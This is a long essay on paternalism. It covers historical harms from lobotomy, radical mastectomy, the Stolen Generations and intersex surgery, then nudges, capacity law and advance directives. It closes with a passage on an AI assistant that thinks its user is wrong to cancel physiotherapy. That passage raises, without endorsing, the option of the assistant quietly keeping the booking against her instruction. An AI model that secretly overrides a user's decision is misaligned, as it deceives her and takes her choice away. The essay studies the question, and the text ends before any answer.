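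In 1936 the neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts performed a lobotomy on their first American patient, Alice Hammatt. Porfyri and Tarantili (2025) recount in *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* that six days later she was agitated and disoriented and had difficulty with language, but the operation was still considered a success. Freeman later adopted a quicker method, pushing an instrument like an ice pick through the eye socket. In 1952 he reported 228 operations in twelve days in West Virginia. By then more than 18,000 Americans had had a lobotomy. In England and Wales surgeons operated on over 10,000 patients between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon. Egas Moniz, who introduced the operation, shared the Nobel Prize in 1949.

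Robin worked at Runwell Hospital in Essex and had prescribed a few leucotomies himself. He tried to match each of 198 patients who had had the operation with a patient of the same sex who had not, who had been admitted at about the same age and had been in hospital about as long. By the end of 1955, 42 of the leucotomised patients and 38 of the others had left and, as far as he could tell, had not gone back to any mental hospital. The operation had not shortened patients' stays or improved their chances of moving to a less restricted ward. He published the results in 1958 as *A Controlled Study of the Effects of Leucotomy*.

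In 1946 Kenneth McKenzie, a Canadian surgeon who performed leukotomies, and a colleague reported on 27 early patients in Ontario and classed only four as total failures, according to the broadcaster TVO. But in *Prefrontal Leukotomy*, McKenzie and Kaczanowski (1964) compared 183 patients with a similar group who had not had the operation and found no significant difference in how many had left hospital after five years. Todkill (1999) calls the finding unexpected.

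Neither study assigned patients at random, so equal results could hide some benefit if doctors had mostly operated on people with the worst prospects. The operation probably did calm some patients. Robin describes an American study of 25 matched pairs in which 44 per cent of the lobotomised patients had improved markedly in hospital, compared with 4 per cent of the others. But the lobotomised patients had also become worse at understanding a situation as a whole, and only one of them had gone home. The evidence that lobotomy didn't help people leave hospital is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never relieved anyone's misery.

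The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950. Elsewhere, its use declined during the 1950s. In *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, Staudt, Herring and colleagues (2019) attribute this decline partly to criticism of the operation's underreported harms but mainly to new drugs, especially chlorpromazine. The largest controlled studies of lobotomy appeared after these drugs were available.

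### Radical mastectomy

The American surgeon William Halsted treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He thought that cancer spread outwards in an orderly way, and that a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove all of it. *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence* reports that in 1907 he showed that at least 40 per cent of his patients were alive after three years, which was better than women did without surgery. That comparison was a good reason to operate, but it could not show whether a smaller operation would have worked as well.

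His operation remained standard until the 1960s. Surgeons often took a sample of the lump and removed the breast under the same anaesthetic, so a woman could go to sleep not knowing whether she had cancer and wake up without a breast. Losing so much skin and muscle also left many women with lasting physical problems. Some surgeons also removed the lymph nodes behind the breastbone to try to improve the results, but *Evolving Trends in Surgical Management of Breast Cancer* notes that this did not help patients live longer.

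In the 1970s the American surgeon Bernard Fisher and his colleagues tested Halsted's operation in a randomised trial called NSABP B-04. They divided 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed normal on examination into three groups. One group had the radical operation. In the other two, surgeons removed only the breast, then either treated the armpit with radiation or took the nodes out later if cancer appeared there. Another 586 women, whose nodes were obviously affected, had either the radical operation or removal of the breast plus radiation. After 25 years, survival did not differ significantly between the treatments in either set of women.

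The trial also cast doubt on Halsted's explanation of how cancer spreads. When surgeons removed the first group's nodes, they found that 44.6 per cent of the women had cancer there. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, about the same proportion of the others must have had cancer in the nodes that surgeons left behind. Yet only 18.5 per cent of women who had neither radiation nor immediate removal of their nodes later needed surgery to remove them. In more than half of the affected women, the cancer left in the armpit never caused trouble there. *Locoregional Treatment for Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reports that Fisher's team could not exclude a difference in survival of a few percentage points.

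Patients helped bring about the change. They and some surgeons had been voicing dissatisfaction since the mid-1960s, and *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* says that the feminist politics of the time helped drive Fisher to run the trial. All the women in B-04 still lost a breast, but in a second trial, with 1,843 women, Fisher's group found that removing only the tumour and a margin around it did not reduce survival. Radiotherapy cut the proportion of women whose cancer returned in the same breast within five years from 27.9 to 7.7 per cent. *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer* reports that twenty-year results confirmed the safety of the smaller operation with radiotherapy.

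### The removal of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children

Australian governments took Indigenous children from their families and placed them in institutions, on missions or with white families. A national inquiry estimated that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were removed from 1910 to 1970, according to a summary in OStatic's *Stolen Generations Bringing Them Home*. The magazine MiNDFOOD dates the official assimilation policy from 1937 to 1969, though removals had begun long before.

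The motives for the removals were mixed. Some officials and missionaries thought they were rescuing children from neglect. But assimilation also meant that Aboriginal people would eventually cease to exist as a separate people, and the inquiry concluded that the removals were an act of genocide, aimed at wiping out Indigenous families and cultures. An official who takes a child in order to end a culture is not acting paternalistically on Dworkin's definition, because he isn't doing it for the child's good. He may still say that he is, and it can be hard to tell from the file whether an official who says this means it.

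Australia did not examine its policy of removing Indigenous children until more than twenty years after the policy ended. SNAICC, an Aboriginal children's organisation, called for an inquiry into the "stolen children" in a statement of 4 August 1991, reprinted in its *Remember Me* (2016). The inquiry spent two years taking evidence from more than 500 Indigenous people, as well as from foster parents and former mission staff, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *About Bringing Them Home*. Its report, *Bringing Them Home*, reached Parliament on 26 May 1997. The National Museum of Australia says the report found that mental illness, substance abuse and family violence were strongly associated with the removals and with the failure to help people heal afterwards.

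That association does not show how much of the later illness the removals caused, because Indigenous families who kept their children were also living with poverty and discrimination. But some of the damage is clear without a comparison group, because a child who grows up without her mother has lost those years with her, however the rest of her life goes. One witness wrote in a submission, quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Bringing them Home* (2012), that "the stolen years that are worth more than any treasure are irrecoverable".

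### Early surgery on intersex children

Some children are born with intersex variations, meaning sex characteristics that are not typically male or female. One cause is congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), in which the adrenal glands make too much male hormone and a girl may be born with an enlarged clitoris. For years, doctors operated as early as possible to make these children's genitals match their assigned sex. According to *Deferring surgical treatment of ambiguous genitalia into adolescence in girls*, doctors hoped to reinforce the child's upbringing as a boy or a girl and to relieve the parents' anxiety, and they expected children to forget surgery done in infancy. They also judged the results soon after the operation, when the results looked good.

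In the 1990s, adults who had these operations as children came forward to say they had difficulty with intercourse, had lost sensation or could not reach orgasm. Studies at several hospitals later confirmed that early surgery could reduce sensitivity and lead to further operations, and that the results could look worse as the child grew up. An international consensus statement in 2005 recommended a more cautious approach.

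But many of the adults concerned do not want surgeons to stop operating on children. In *Early Genital Surgery in Disorders/Differences of Sex Development*, 66 per cent of people with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) thought infancy or childhood was the right age for genital surgery. So did 60 per cent of people with XY chromosomes whose bodies respond to male hormones. Between 11 and 21 per cent of each group said they would have been better off without surgery in childhood or adolescence. In *Women's response regarding timing of genital surgery in congenital adrenal hyperplasia*, a survey of 62 women, 39 per cent approved of early surgery, 19 per cent preferred puberty or later, and 42 per cent had no opinion.

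These answers are hard to interpret. People who had early surgery are more likely to approve of it, perhaps because it went well for them, but they have also never lived in the body they would otherwise have had. Most patients surveyed in *Perception of women with classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia and their parents* were satisfied, but 53.2 per cent had been too young to remember the operation. In the survey of 62 women, those who favoured early surgery were less likely to have had vaginal surgery, so some of the approval may come from women who had smaller operations.

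Some people who waited for surgery are also unhappy with the timing. *Long-Term Evaluation of Patients Undergoing Genitoplasty due to Disorders of Sex Development* reports that 74 per cent of those who had surgery as adolescents, and 78 per cent of those who had it as adults, thought it had come late. But the study left out anyone who waited and then decided against surgery, and those people are the most likely to support waiting.

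Clinicians disagree partly because "early surgery" covers different operations. Separating a vagina and urethra that share one opening can sometimes prevent infections, while reducing the size of a clitoris mainly changes how it looks. Clinicians also differ in how much weight they give to the parents' distress, or to the risk that a child will feel different at school. Several countries have changed the law. In 2015, Malta banned surgery on a child's sex characteristics if it could wait until the child was able to consent, and Germany restricted such surgery in 2021. In many other places, parents and doctors may still decide.

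### Why the people responsible did not find out

Doctors who chose patients for lobotomy believed they knew how those patients would fare without it. Hare (1952) writes in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* that doctors in Bristol picked people with "negligible chances of spontaneous improvement". Such predictions were often too gloomy. Robin describes an American project whose doctors regarded all their subjects as virtually hopeless. Seven months later, eleven of the patients given brain surgery had left hospital, but so had four of those who were not operated on. Recovery was fairly common even before modern drugs. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* cites figures showing that 72.5 per cent of patients admitted with schizophrenia between 1943 and 1952 left hospital within ten years. A surgeon who operated on a patient who was about to recover anyway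 would naturally take credit for the recovery.

The operation also brought patients a good deal of attention, often after years of neglect. In West Virginia, Freeman's patients attended lectures on how to recover and went home within a fortnight if possible, while the patients he compared them with stayed on the ward. Without a fair comparison, almost anything seems to work. In 1957 a researcher called Foulds went through the treatment trials in two psychiatric journals, and Robin gives his results:

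| Trials reporting success | Without a control group | With a control group |
|---|---|---|
| First journal | 75 of 76 | 8 of 23 |
| Second journal | 16 of 19 | 1 of 12 |

Complaints might have made the doctors less optimistic, but the doctors explained them away. Freeman and his colleagues warned families to expect an "echo" period after a lobotomy, when the patient might become irritable and defiant and her old complaints might return. They urged relatives to be firm and patient. This warning made it look normal for a patient to get worse at home during recovery. Moniz suggested that the doctors had not known their patients very well, so those who seemed apathetic after the operation might have been apathetic before it.

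Some patients could not complain because the treatment had taken away their ability to notice what was wrong. In 1947 the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander reported that lobotomised patients always said no when he asked whether they had changed for the worse, although they no longer reacted to some situations as they had before. A child who has surgery at six months cannot compare herself with how she was before, and a child taken from her family at two may not remember them.

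The woman's complaints in the care home could be explained away too. If she keeps asking to go home, a nurse may write "agitated" in her notes, and her son may think she is ungrateful after all the trouble he took. Either might be right, since people with dementia become agitated and parents can be ungrateful. But if the son can't think of anything she could say that would make him doubt the move, he has stopped learning from her.

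In all four cases, the people who intervened also chose what counted as success. Hospital staff wanted quieter wards, and Robin points out that a patient could become more demented but quieter, and so more acceptable to everyone around her. Freeman's own follow-up of 3,000 patients, *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, acknowledges that some hospitals used the operation more to control disturbed behaviour than to get patients home. Researchers who examined patients' brains in 1949 found that improvement and personality change went with roughly the same surgical damage. The doctors may therefore have been recording one effect twice, once as a benefit and once as a side effect. A surgeon who judges an infant's genitals by their appearance also uses a measure that suits him, because he can see the result at once, whereas sensation will matter to the patient fifteen years later.

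Damage often appears after the person who caused it has changed jobs or retired. In one group of lobotomy patients, 7.8 per cent had developed epilepsy after six months and 12.3 per cent after two years. In another group, the first fit came on average more than three years after the operation. A hospital that checked its patients after three months would have missed most of these cases. Young British psychiatrists did much of the follow-up, but they changed hospitals so often that they rarely saw how patients fared in the long run. A surgeon who operates on a baby's genitals may have retired before the patient has her first sexual relationship.

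These interventions could not be undone, which made them harder to learn from and mistakes more serious. A doctor who suspects that a drug is making a patient apathetic can stop it and see whether she livens up, but nobody could reconnect a leucotomy patient's frontal lobes to check. Robin thought that a treatment as serious as leucotomy also attracted doctors who already believed in it, since nobody would cut into a brain on a hunch. Such doctors would find it hard to leave half their patients untreated for a trial, so the most drastic treatments could be the last to be properly tested.

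### Were the signs visible at the time?

Four notorious cases can easily make the people involved look foolish, and treatments that critics attacked but later studies vindicated are not covered here. Doctors in the 1930s had very little to offer people with severe mental illness. In *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*, Jansson defends Moniz by pointing out that no effective treatment for schizophrenia existed, and says the operation at least made life more bearable for patients and those around them. A fair test is what a conscientious person could have known before the practice ended.

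Doctors knew a great deal about the problems with lobotomy while it was still in use. In July 1936, the psychiatrist who had supplied Moniz's first patients told a meeting in Paris that they had come back to him "diminished". Freeman and Watts themselves wrote about the importance of controlled studies in 1942. According to a 1943 British report on 50 patients, nobody was worse after the operation, although two of them had died from it. In 1946, R. Strom-Olsen, a doctor at Runwell, published a long list of changes he had seen in patients, including selfishness, apathy and less affection for others.

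A doctor who wanted reassurance could also find it in published research. In 1951 Friedman and his colleagues reported, in *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients*, that about 37 per cent of lobotomised patients had left hospital, compared with only 2 per cent of the control group. They described the two groups as closely matched, but Robin found that they differed significantly in sex, age, length of stay and six of 26 kinds of symptom. The control group consisted of patients whose relatives had refused the operation. Few busy doctors would have repeated the calculations, so a doctor who relied on that study is harder to blame than one who relied on Moniz's first twenty cases.

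Surgeons had less evidence to guide them with breast cancer. In 1907 nobody ran randomised trials in surgery, and Halsted's patients were doing better than women who had no operation. But in the 1950s patients were still dying of widespread cancer after radical surgery, as *Development of the Breast Surgical Oncology Fellowship in the United States* points out, which was hard to explain if the surgeon had removed the cancer before it spread. The American surgeon George Crile was questioning the operation, and others were already doing smaller ones. This was reason enough to run a trial well before 1971, though it didn't prove that less surgery was as safe.

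The distress caused by removing Indigenous children was plain from the beginning, without a clinical trial. Mothers hid their children and begged officials not to take them. Those in charge either thought the distress would pass or did not care. Better follow-up might have changed the minds of officials who sincerely believed that the children would be happier, but it would not have swayed anyone who wanted Aboriginal families to disappear.

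Early surgery on intersex children is the best test of whether these signs are useful, because nobody yet has the benefit of hindsight. Surgeons had operated for decades before adult patients made them look at the long-term results, and even now few studies include people who never had surgery. The same gaps should have worried doctors about lobotomy. But most new treatments lack long-term results at first, and plenty turn out well. The gaps are a strong reason to collect better evidence, but a surgeon can't predict from them alone whether a particular child will be glad in twenty years to have had the operation.

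## When is it justified to decide for someone else, and how?

A helper who believes a person is making a mistake has many options short of taking the decision from her, and he needs stronger reasons the more of it he takes. The woman's son could explain the danger, make the safer option easier, or wait and see how she manages. If she became unable to decide, he could follow any instructions she had left, or choose for her. The most intrusive option is to force her to move while she understands the risk and refuses.

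According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who opposes paternalism towards a child, but on the paternalist if the person is an adult of sound mind. A paternalist might meet that burden by showing that interference does more good than harm, or by arguing that it protects the person's autonomy in the long run, for example by keeping her from a drug that would destroy her mind. Contractualists ask instead what everyone would agree to in advance, given suitable knowledge and motives. We know that we can become depressed, so we might all agree that others should briefly stop us from killing ourselves. It is much harder to believe that we would all agree to let our children choose where we live.

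### Explaining

Telling the woman about the danger leaves the decision with her. In the model of facts and values, advice she believed did far better than overriding her.

The main objection to relying on information is that it often changes nothing, as Conly says of smokers who have heard the warnings for years. Information is also hard to give neutrally. If a third of people in the woman's position fall again within a year, she may react differently to hearing that than to hearing that two thirds don't. Her son can easily tell her both, but if he repeats the figures at every Sunday lunch, he is pressuring her rather than informing her.

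Passing information about someone to the authorities is more intrusive than it looks. American states require certain people to report suspected abuse of older adults, and many include self-neglect. *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse* (Kohn, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that these laws make older people safer or better off. Protective agencies investigated about 62 per cent of the reports they received in 2020. A person with capacity can usually refuse the services the agencies offer, but she can't undo the report, and she may stop confiding in the doctor who made it.

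### Making one option easier

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge, a gentler way to influence choices. They define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a school cafeteria can put fruit at eye level. They call their approach libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because every option stays open, and paternalistic because it aims to promote people's good as they themselves see it.

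The best argument for nudges is that somebody has to arrange the options anyway. A cafeteria must put something at eye level, and an employer must decide what happens to staff who never fill in the pension form. It follows that there will be a default, but not that the employer knows which one is best for his staff, or that he may exploit their inertia to keep them in it. Some nudges also work by misleading people. Painting the lines on a road closer together before a bend slows drivers down by making them think they are going faster than they are, whereas a reminder about the bend would give them a reason to slow down.

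The best-known nudge is automatic enrolment, in which an employer signs staff up for a retirement plan unless they opt out. It greatly increases participation early on, but the gap narrows as workers who weren't automatically enrolled join on their own. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows in a graph that about 25 per cent of workers hired before automatic enrolment were in the plan after one month and about 80 per cent after 20 months.

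*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimated the long-run effect on saving at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone raised retirement saving by 0.6 per cent of income, or about $300 a year on a salary of $50,000. Adding automatic increases where enrolment was already automatic raised saving by another 0.2 per cent of income. Across the nine firms, the average effect was 77 per cent smaller than the estimate produced using the assumptions of early research.

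Early studies missed several later developments. Employees who were not automatically enrolled gradually raised their own contributions. Many people left their jobs before they had a right to all of their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash. Automatic increases were also less popular than researchers had thought. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent the third.

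The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was only nine firms and because Choi and colleagues assumed that employees who leave join a firm with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there. When they raised the assumed acceptance of automatic increases to the level seen at Vanguard, a large investment company, the estimated effect of the increases alone rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of income.

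These results should partly reassure libertarians, since people who disliked the increases did refuse them. They are more awkward for paternalists, who had hoped that a slight interference would bring a large benefit. One remedy Choi and colleagues suggest is to make it harder for people to withdraw their savings when they change jobs. That might well work, but it would do so by taking away an option that a nudge is supposed to leave open.

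### Waiting

The son can also postpone his own decision. Suppose that selling the house and moving his mother for good has a 0.6 chance of making her life better by 5 units and a 0.4 chance of making it worse by 5. If he does it today, the expected value is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.

If he waits, he will find out which it would be, perhaps from how she copes over the winter or from a short stay in the home. Suppose that waiting costs 0.5, because she is in some danger and everyone is worried. He then moves her only if it would help, and otherwise leaves things as they are, so the expected value is

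0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Waiting is better because it loses only 0.5 and removes a 0.4 chance of losing 5, which is an expected loss of 2. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Its size depends on how much he learns by waiting, what happens in the meantime, and whether he can reverse the move.

| What the son does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Moves her for good today | 1 |
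| Waits and finds out for certain | 2.5 |
| Waits, but the evidence points the right way only 70 per cent of the time | 1 |
| Waits and finds out for certain, but a good move is by then worth only 2 | 0.7 |
| Moves her today, keeps the house, and can bring her back at a total loss of 1 | 2.6 |

Here, a reversible move does slightly better than waiting, because he learns from the move and loses little if it fails. This is why it usually makes sense to try reversible steps first. The result depends on the move being reversible in practice. If she loses the strength to climb her stairs while she is away, keeping the house won't be enough to bring her back.

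Delay can itself cause irreversible harm. A drug that dissolves the clot in a stroke patient's brain helps only in the first few hours, so a doctor who waits for the family to agree may in effect decide against treatment. In the example, waiting is better than moving her today only if a good move would still be worth more than 2.5, half its original value, after the wait. If she spends three months in a hospital bed at eighty-five while others discuss her future, she may become too weak to go home, and they will in effect have chosen the care home without admitting it.

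The son needs nobody's permission to postpone selling the house, but making his mother postpone something she wants interferes with her and needs justification. A short delay is easiest to justify when the person might be about to do something irreversible while in a temporary state, as with the suicidal person contractualists have in mind. But a helper may keep extending the delay until it amounts to a refusal, so it should have an end date and a question it is meant to answer.

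None of these figures includes the wrong of overriding someone. If the woman can decide for herself and has said no, her son isn't justified in moving her just because the expected value is positive.

### Who can decide

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when someone may decide for an adult. The starting assumption is that she has capacity, meaning that she can make the decision herself. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't, and an unwise decision alone doesn't prove that she lacks capacity.

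The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) sets out Northern Ireland's test of capacity and describes the English and Welsh one as materially the same. A person lacks capacity if she can't do one of these things, because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision;
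2. retain it, which in practice means for long enough to decide;
3. use and weigh it;
4. communicate what she has decided.

The test applies to one decision at a time, so the woman might be able to choose her carers but not to sell her house. This is much better than judging her incompetent in general, because she loses control only over the decisions she can't make.

Whether someone has weighed the risks is the hardest part of capacity to judge fairly. An assessor who thinks safety matters most may conclude that a woman who wants to stay in her own home hasn't weighed the risk. The judge in KK's case thought all the experts had misjudged her capacity. A better test is to ask the person what she thinks will happen if she falls at night. If she describes lying on a cold floor and waiting a long time for help, and still wants to stay, she has weighed the risk.

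### Instructions from an earlier self

Once a person can't decide for herself, medical ethics usually gives priority to her advance directive, if she made one. If she didn't, a surrogate uses substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would have chosen. If nobody can tell what that is, the surrogate does what is best for her. This order keeps the decision as close as possible to her own will. In practice, though, surrogates often wrongly predict what she would have chosen.

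English law follows only the first part of this sequence. An adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must respect her refusal if it is valid and applies to the situation. If she has neither made such a refusal nor appointed an attorney, whoever is caring for her must act in her best interests. That means considering her past and present wishes and feelings, along with her beliefs and values, and consulting the people close to her. Substituted judgement is therefore part of the best-interests decision but doesn't settle it.

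The best argument for following earlier instructions is that the person made them herself, when she was able to decide. The objection is that she didn't know what her later life would be like. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, she may withdraw or change an advance refusal at any time while she has capacity, and a withdrawal needn't be in writing. The refusal therefore binds her only after she has lost the ability to change her mind, whereas a smoker who tells his wife to hide his cigarettes can still ask for them back.

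Some people want their instructions followed even if they later object. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders the sailors to ignore him if he begs for release. A person with bipolar disorder may likewise ask her doctors to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she then objects. When Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 people in Britain with the disorder in 2021, 82 per cent favoured the idea. They usually knew from experience how they behaved when ill, so they could judge their future state better than most people who write instructions.

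The sailors can reasonably hold Ulysses to his order because he will soon be himself again, can then say whether they did right, and will have lost only an hour. Dementia is a harder case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy every day. He imagined that years earlier she had asked not to be treated for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argued that doctors should follow that request and let her die, because it expressed her view of her whole life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should look after the woman in front of them, who may no longer care about her earlier plans.

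In 2016, a Dutch doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested it in writing but had since given mixed signals about wanting to die. The doctor put a sedative in the patient's coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she drew back. The courts acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such written requests.

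Dworkin is right that losing capacity doesn't cancel everything a person decided before. But an earlier instruction should count for less when it requires something irreversible and the patient now resists it. If the doctor waits, she may live for some time in a way she once dreaded, but if the doctor goes ahead and has misread her, nobody can correct the mistake. This reason for discounting an instruction doesn't apply to an unconscious patient, who isn't resisting it. Doctors shouldn't ignore every refusal that could lead to death, since that would make advance refusals pointless for the treatments people most want to refuse.

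### Support before substitution

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the practice of deciding for people who fail a test of mental capacity. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. A supporter might explain a tenancy in plain words or help someone tell her doctor what she wants, but the person being supported makes the decision. If helpers make a real effort and still can't find out what she wants, the committee says they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

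The strongest reason to accept this is that a person's ability to decide depends partly on the help she gets. The woman might fail a test of that ability at nine without her hearing aid, then pass it at eleven with it in and her neighbour beside her.

For someone who is unconscious, the committee's standard is close to substituted judgement, so the dispute is largely about wording. The main disagreement is about people whose wishes are clear but seem to come from an illness, such as a woman who refuses food because she thinks her neighbours have poisoned it. If helpers must follow her present will, she may starve, but if they may follow what she would want when well, they are overriding her, whatever they call it. Supporters can also steer a person's decision. A son who explains to his mother only the dangers of staying may get the answer he wants, and the decision will be recorded as hers.

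There are few controlled studies of supported decision-making, but researchers have tested one form of it in psychiatry, the joint crisis plan. An independent facilitator helps a patient and her clinicians agree in advance what should happen if she becomes ill again. In a British trial published in 2004, Claire Henderson and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people either to make a plan or not. Over 15 months, doctors used compulsory powers on 13 per cent of those with a plan and 27 per cent of the others. A larger trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues in 2013, with 569 people, found almost no difference, with 18 per cent in the plan group and 20 per cent in the other. Clinicians in the second trial had often done the planning in routine meetings that took little account of what patients wanted. The plans may therefore work only if clinicians take them seriously, or the first result may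 have been partly due to chance.

### Is a contented resident consenting?

A person who can't decide where to live may still be plainly happy or unhappy with their home, and British law has recently changed how much this matters. The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone deprived of liberty the right to a court review. In the 2014 case Cheshire West, the Supreme Court held that people who lack capacity are deprived of liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and it made no difference whether the person was content.

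The ruling entitled far more people to an independent check than the system could handle. *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) reports that requests for authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in 2023/24. *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) puts the backlog at more than 120,000 cases.

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled Cheshire West. Judges must now look at the person's whole situation, including the purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and how the person responds to it. Someone who lacks capacity can also give "valid consent" to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer that she consents.

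Solicitors Journal gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door, calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. The old rule counted her as deprived of her liberty, but the new one may not. The best case for the change is that assessors have limited time and should spend it on residents who hammer on the door. The change also gives weight to feelings that the old test ignored.

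Disability charities reacted to the ruling with alarm, as the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports, and they have good reason to worry. A resident who seems content may only have given up hope of leaving, and her apparent happiness could now mean that no independent person checks whether she has. The staff who judge her mood are the people who would otherwise have to apply for authorisation. An early case also shows that even a resident who can't consent may not count as deprived of liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a judge's finding that a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities didn't understand his supported placement well enough to consent to it. The judge still decided that he wasn't deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions were protective and fairly normal for someone with his needs.

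The ruling covers only confinement. The Care Quality Commission's regulatory guidance, *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026), stresses that a resident's "valid consent" to where she lives isn't consent to care or treatment, and that homes must still act in her best interests.

### Against a competent refusal

The best case for coercing someone who understands the risk is one where the interference is slight, the danger is grave, and almost everyone subject to it wants to avoid that danger. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly proposes four conditions for a coercive law:

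1. The law prevents something that really is contrary to people's own long-term ends.
2. It actually works.
3. Its benefits are greater than its costs, including the psychological ones.
4. It is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

Helmet laws plausibly meet all four conditions, except for riders who value feeling the wind more than a longer life. Involuntary commitment in doubtful cases in Allegheny County seems to have failed the second. A government that applied the conditions honestly would drop many of its rules. The main objection, which is Groll's, is that the conditions count a competent person's refusal only as a possible drawback of intervening.

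Mental health law allows coercion that is not allowed elsewhere in medicine. A competent patient may refuse cancer treatment even if she will die without it, but in England and Wales doctors can medicate a detained psychiatric patient who has capacity and refuses. At present, they need a second opinion only after three months.

Parliament has passed a reform, the *Mental Health Act 2025*, that would give such refusals more weight. Except in some emergencies, doctors would need a second opinion and a "compelling reason" before giving medication to a detained patient who competently refuses it. The same would apply if she can't decide now but refused it in a valid advance decision. Doctors would have a compelling reason whenever there is no suitable alternative or she has refused all of them. The reform should therefore help a patient who rejects one drug but accepts a suitable alternative,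 but doctors could still medicate a patient who rejects every drug if they obtained a second opinion.

The rules on urgent electroconvulsive therapy, which passes an electric current through the brain, come closer to putting reversible steps first. Doctors could give it even if a competent patient refused it, provided a second doctor certified that it was immediately necessary to save the patient's life. They could also give it to prevent a serious deterioration, but only if the treatment was "not irreversible".

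The reform would also tighten the grounds for detention. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, doctors would have to find that serious harm may follow without detention, and consider its nature, degree and likelihood. Patients would get help to write advance choice documents, which set out what they want if they become ill. Clinicians could depart from one but would have to give a reason, according to NHS Providers, which represents English health service trusts.

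Patients will have to wait for most of this. The charity Rethink Mental Illness, in its guide *The Mental Health Act 2025*, expects the first main changes in 2027 at the earliest and the rest over ten years. The lawyers Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2026), in *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, don't expect them before 2028 or 2029. They also warn that there are already delays in finding doctors to give second opinions, and that the new system won't work without more money.

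### The woman and her stairs

The son should start with what his mother can refuse or undo. He can tell her what a broken hip usually involves, ask what she is afraid of, and offer a second rail and an alarm to wear round her neck. If she agrees, he could arrange for a physiotherapist to come every Tuesday unless she cancels, which should take only one telephone call. If she is willing, she could spend a month in the home while he keeps the house heated and her bed made up. They should agree on the date of her return before she goes, so that she doesn't have to win an argument to leave.

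He should also ask her now what she would want if she could no longer decide. She might say that she would put up with a care home once she stopped recognising her own kitchen, or that she would rather have a bad year at home than five good ones elsewhere. She can write this down and choose who will act for her. Her answer will be much more useful to him than his own guess. She may also be more willing to talk about a future illness than about last month's fall.

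If his mother has capacity and still refuses, he should not move her. The case for moving her is weak even on Conly's terms, which were meant for laws rather than family decisions. Her chief aim may be to stay at home, there is little evidence that moving would lengthen her life, and fitting a rail costs less than moving her. He may go on disagreeing with her. He may also stop driving to her house four nights a week if he can't keep it up, as long as he tells her in good time and doesn't use it as a threat.

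If she loses capacity, her refusal no longer settles the matter, but her wish to be at home is still a strong reason to keep her there. The social worker should look for the least restrictive arrangement that would work, and could try a month of care at home, as the judge did for Manuela Sykes. If that fails and she has to move, someone other than her son or the staff should visit her in private and ask how she is.

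It is different if one night she has a high fever, doesn't know where she is and tells him not to ring for an ambulance. He should ring anyway, because waiting could kill her, a few days in hospital will probably leave her able to go home, and he can ask her what she wants when the fever has gone.

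## When should an AI system defer to a person it believes is mistaken?

AI assistants can now book appointments, order goods and send messages on a person's behalf, so they can override people much as relatives and doctors do. Suppose a woman has agreed to weekly visits from a physiotherapist, and an assistant on her phone manages the bookings. She tells it, "Cancel the physiotherapist." The assistant has access to her medical letters and calculates that she will very likely be worse off without the exercise. That is all we mean by saying it "believes" she is mistaken, whether or not it has a mind. It could cancel, try to change her mind, or leave the booking in place without telling her.

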